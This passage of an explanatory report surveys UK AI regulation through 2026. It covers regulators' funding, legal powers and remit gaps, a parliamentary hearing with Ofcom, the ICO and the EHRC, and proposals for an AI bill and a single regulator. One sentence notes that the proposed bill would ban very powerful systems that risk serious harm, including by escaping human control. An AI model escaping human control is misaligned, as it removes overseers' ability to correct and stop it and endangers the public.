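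The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already called the sum "clearly insufficient" in May 2024, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024). The committee broadly supported leaving AI to existing regulators, according to Tech Monitor. It wanted the next government to agree further funding with them, "commensurate to the scale of the task". In a committee press release, its chair, Greg Clark, said he was concerned that regulators were under-resourced compared with the finance available to major developers.

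Developers' budgets are a weak guide to how much money a regulator needs. A regulator doesn't have to spend as much as the companies it inspects, and one with strong legal powers can make them produce much of the evidence. Developers' budgets matter more for recruitment, because regulators and developers compete for the same engineers. The scale of the task is a better guide, but using it would have required the estimates of need that ministers had requested and mostly not received. The committee was probably right that £10 million was too little for thirteen regulators, though nobody had worked out how much would be enough.

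### Funding in 2026

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026 that the Labour government had recently announced an AI capability fund for regulators, to be run through the Regulatory Innovation Office, a government body. In that answer, transcribed in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he did not say how much the fund was worth or link it to the earlier £10 million. He was worried that people who misuse AI could automate faster than the regulators trying to stop them. He was more encouraged by Ofcom, which he said had very significantly increased its hiring of machine-learning engineers. Three weeks earlier, though, Ofcom had given the committee the same figure for its AI experts as in 2024.

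Stephenson had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government's first step should be to fund existing regulators properly, including for work they do together. In September the committee went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which discusses regulators' resourcing among the problems with existing protections and calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. A new body would need its own budget and would probably try to recruit some of the same specialists, so it could make the EHRC's position harder unless the government funded both. The government's reply was due by 14 November but had still not appeared on 1 December, when campaigners and experts complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

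## Legal powers and gaps in remit

Extra money only helps a regulator that the law already allows to act. In their 2024 updates, the financial regulators were largely content with the law, the CMA was waiting for new powers, and Ofcom promised to look for gaps. A regulator that struggles to deal with AI may have any of three problems:

- It lacks a legal power. The firm and the activity are within its remit, but it can't take a particular step, such as testing a product before sale. Only a change in the law can fix this.
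- It has a remit gap. The law doesn't put the activity under the regulator, or does so only doubtfully. This usually takes legislation too, and Parliament has to decide who gets the job.
- It lacks the means. It has the power and the remit but not the staff, skills or money to use them, which was largely the EHRC's complaint.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used a similar list of powers, coordination and resourcing in *Governance of AI*, published in May 2024. The committee welcomed the government's confirmation that it would analyse whether regulators needed new powers. Ministers had therefore asked regulators to apply the white paper principles before checking whether existing law was enough.

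### The Bank of England and the FCA

Woods and Breeden told ministers that the Bank's framework was "well equipped" to deal with AI in the firms it regulates. They described the Bank's approach as technology-agnostic, meaning its rules do not usually require or forbid particular technologies. The PRA's principles on model risk, for example, apply to every model a bank uses, including models it buys from other companies. The PRA expects banks to check more complex models more closely.

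The principles do not require banks to make machine-learning models explainable, and leave each bank to define "explainable". Woods and Breeden acknowledged that large language models make explainability harder to apply. The framework is adequate for holding a bank responsible for a model it can't fully explain, but too weak for anyone who thinks banks should not use such models at all. The deputy governors also named four areas where clearer rules might help: data management, model risk, governance, and operational resilience, including reliance on outside suppliers. The Bank could clarify its rules in these areas without new powers from Parliament.

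The FCA took a similar position but was more open to change. According to Katten's *UK regulator updates its approach to AI*, the FCA thought its existing framework supported the five principles but might consider adapting it later. JD Supra reported that the FCA saw a possible need for more focus on testing and understanding AI models. But in its current statement of its approach, the FCA now rules out extra regulations for AI because existing frameworks "mitigate many of the risks", which implies that some risks remain. The FCA can write many of its own rules, so this is more a choice about how to regulate than a limit on its powers.

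In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee said that the financial regulators were not "doing enough" about AI, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*. One of its examples was the regime for critical third parties, which would give regulators oversight of major cloud and AI suppliers. More than a year after the regime began, no firm had been designated under it, as Mortgage Soup's *MPs warn UK regulators are lagging on AI risks in finance* reported. Parliament had already legislated for these powers, but the regulators could not use them until the Treasury designated a firm.

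### The CMA's digital markets powers

The CMA had the clearest case of a missing power in 2024. It looked to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, then still in Parliament, to strengthen its powers in competition and consumer protection, according to Akin Gump's *Competition & Markets Authority publishes its AI strategic update* (2024). In an overview that January, the CMA (2024) explained that the bill would let it designate firms with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity as having "strategic market status", and then set rules for how they behave in that activity.

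The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* became law in May 2024. The investigatory powers in Part 1 let the CMA require a firm to carry out a test or demonstration. The CMA could, for example, make a firm change how its algorithm ranks sellers and report what happens. Documents demanded under older powers would show how the firm described the algorithm, but not necessarily how the algorithm behaved.

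The digital markets regime took effect in January 2025. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search. The designation covered the AI summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The consumer part of the Act is broader and applies to a small company selling an AI product as well as to Google. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide whether a business has broken consumer law, and to fine it, without first going to court.

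Parliament therefore gave the CMA most of the powers it said it was waiting for. Staff numbers at its Digital Markets Unit later fell, which raises a separate concern about whether the CMA has enough people to use those powers.

### Ofcom and the sector regulators

In its 2024 update, Ofcom said it focused on the services it regulates rather than the technology behind them, and promised to examine possible gaps. This approach works well when AI changes how a familiar service operates. For example, a broadcaster must follow the same rules on harmful material whether a person or an AI wrote the script. The approach is less effective for new kinds of service created by AI, because the law may have no category for them.

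The MHRA planned to change the law to move many AI products out of the lowest risk class of medical device. Software would still count as a medical device only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose. A general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms may therefore be outside the MHRA's remit, even if it gives the same advice as a regulated product.

ONR and HSE enforce broad duties to control risk, which apply to AI without mentioning it. ONR can also refuse permission for significant changes at a nuclear site. HSE plans to issue guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, which suggests that employers need help understanding their existing duties, not that HSE needs new powers.

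Other remit gaps appear where a regulator oversees the organisation using AI but not the company supplying it. Ofgem regulates mainly through licences, so it can hold an electricity network responsible for an AI system but usually can't act against the unlicensed developer. In education, Ofsted inspects schools and Ofqual regulates exam boards, but neither approves the software that schools buy. A witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that education regulators have no explicit remit over schools' use of technology, according to the UK Parliament's transcript. Even without an explicit remit, an inspector can criticise a school that uses AI badly.

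The gap in legal services predates AI. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. General legal advice is not one of them, so a company can sell a chatbot that gives such advice without coming under any regulator that the Legal Services Board oversees. Consumer and data protection law still apply to the company.

### The hearing of February 2026

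The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC on 4 February 2026. William Malcolm said that the ICO had sufficient powers to intervene, and that its remit runs from the training of a model to the apps on somebody's phone, wherever personal data is involved. His answer did not settle whether the law is adequate for harms that don't involve personal data, and he accepted that there were "open questions" about foundation models.

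Malcolm also described problems inside the ICO's remit. People have a right to have their data deleted, but it may not be possible to delete it from a trained model. The law requires organisations to use as little personal data as possible, but using less can make a model more biased. The ICO can address some of these tensions with guidance, though Malcolm thought the government should look at some of them too.

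The ICO was about to gain more powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It would be able to compel witnesses and to require a technical report on an AI system, written by an outside expert at the provider's expense. Such reports would also help with a shortage of resources, because the ICO could have a system examined without employing all the necessary experts itself. The Act also requires the ICO to produce a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In February it was still waiting for ministers to lay the necessary regulations.

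Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said he could not immediately think of anything outside the remits of all three regulators, but later in the hearing he gave an example of disinformation that is legal and not of a kind the law treats as harmful to children. He knew of no UK body that regulated it. Parliament deliberately left it out of the Online Safety Act 2023, and many people would want to keep that gap for the sake of free speech. Ofcom also has no powers over the development of AI models before somebody uses them in a service. It relied on working with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

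Mary-Ann Stephenson said that the EHRC lacked capacity more than powers, which matches its 2024 update. She also saw areas that might need more regulation. HMRC, the tax authority, had used AI to look for people still claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and 63 per cent of those it identified had not left permanently. Equality and data protection law applied, but no specialist regulator oversaw the benefits system as health regulators oversee hospitals.

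Computer Weekly's headline on the hearing, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, reflected the EHRC's view, but Ofcom's most specific difficulty was with the limits of its remit.

### Chatbots and recruitment tools

The Online Safety Act does not cover some AI chatbots, and more staff at Ofcom would not change that. The Act applies to services where users share content with each other, search services, and providers of pornography. A chatbot built into a social network can fall under the Act, particularly when people post what it produces. Ofcom was already investigating X over Grok, the chatbot on its platform. But a chatbot falls outside the Act if it only interacts with one user at a time, does not search the web and does not produce pornography.

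A teenager could therefore receive the same dangerous advice from two chatbots, only one of which would fall within Ofcom's remit. Ofcom's 60 or so AI experts could explain how the other chatbot works, but Ofcom could not use the Act against its provider. The ICO could act if the provider had misused personal data, but that is a separate problem from bad advice. Later in February 2026, the government said it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. This would give Ofcom a much wider remit, but those duties would not cover harmful advice that is legal.

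With biased recruitment tools, the EHRC's problem is mostly a lack of resources rather than legal powers. The Equality Act 2010 applies whether a manager or a program sorts job applications. If an employer's software gives women lower scores for no good reason, the EHRC can demand evidence about how it works, but it may lack the resources to analyse that evidence and bring a case. Stephenson described a similar case that the EHRC supported, in which an Uber Eats driver could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's help.

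The Equality Act's main duties fall on the employer that uses recruitment software, not on the developer that sold it. If 500 employers bought the same biased tool, the EHRC might have to pursue them one by one or rely on narrower rules about helping others to discriminate. The EHRC is therefore short of resources to act against employers, and there is something close to a gap in its remit over developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later concluded that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations using their systems.

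### The case for a single regulator

At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti made the case for a dedicated AI regulator by comparing AI with medicines. She said that drug companies do much good but can also do much damage, and that nobody would leave medicines to privacy and human rights regulators alone. She asked whether any of the three witnesses could approve or refuse a new AI product before its release. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that the ICO had no veto, although organisations must consult it about some high-risk uses of data.

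Coordination between regulators is also a problem. Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, argued that several regulators without AI expertise amount in practice to "no competent regulator at all". That is too harsh on Ofcom, which employs people who have built AI tools, but he is right that the person harmed often has to work out who is responsible. A job applicant rejected by software may not know that the employer used it, let alone whether to complain to the EHRC or the ICO.

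Breeze replied that the answer depends on whether AI is more like electricity or medicine. If it is more like electricity, it makes sense to leave it to the regulators of the sectors it affects most. He was open to a coordinating body but wanted it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom. He also said that someone would have to deal with products that cross regulatory boundaries, such as companion and therapy chatbots. Stephenson said that AI "is not one thing" and put funding for existing regulators first. Both had an institutional interest in keeping their regulators' roles, but their objection is still sound, because a central body would need to understand broadcasting, employment and medicine, or work with regulators that do.

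A new regulator would be most useful for closing gaps in remit, since Parliament could make it responsible for whatever existing regulators do not cover. It would also be a suitable body to hold a power to approve high-risk systems before release. It would help much less with a shortage of resources. Parliament could also close some gaps without creating a new body, as it did for the CMA.

### Calls for an AI bill

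The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026 and recommended a single statutory regulator that would monitor harms, set codes of practice, impose sanctions and give the public one place to raise concerns. The committee said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. This is true of most AI products but not all, because the law already requires independent checks on riskier medical devices before sale.

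Under the proposed law described in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), obligations would increase with risk, so a shopping assistant would face lighter rules than a system that could seriously harm people's rights. High-risk systems would need prior approval, and both developers and users would have to take steps to prevent harm. The bill would ban some uses outright, including software that infers people's emotions. It would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

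In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified further gaps, mainly about the most advanced models, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous work. None of the thirteen regulators has a general remit over the development of the most advanced models, and companies cooperate with the AI Security Institute voluntarily.

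The government kept to its approach. Lord Wood of Anfield told the Lords in September that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems at the point of use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government's response to the Joint Committee came out on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators. The campaigners' letter complaining that there had been no response was dated 17 November, before the response appeared, although Open Rights Group posted it later.

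Prime Minister Andy Burnham took questions on AI from the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. The exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), included a quoted warning from the AI Security Institute that companies were using AI to build their next models. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated countries should agree common principles before Britain passed an AI bill. He hoped for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that some safeguards might have to come sooner. He also acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which allows ministers to add some requirements, did not fully deal with AI.

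Waiting for other countries makes some sense for the most advanced models, which a few companies develop and sell around the world. The case for waiting is weaker for recruitment software or AI in the benefits system, because Parliament can regulate British employers and public bodies without an international agreement. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024. If it waits for the 2027 summit, more than three years will have passed since that promise, and it has set no timetable for a bill after the summit.
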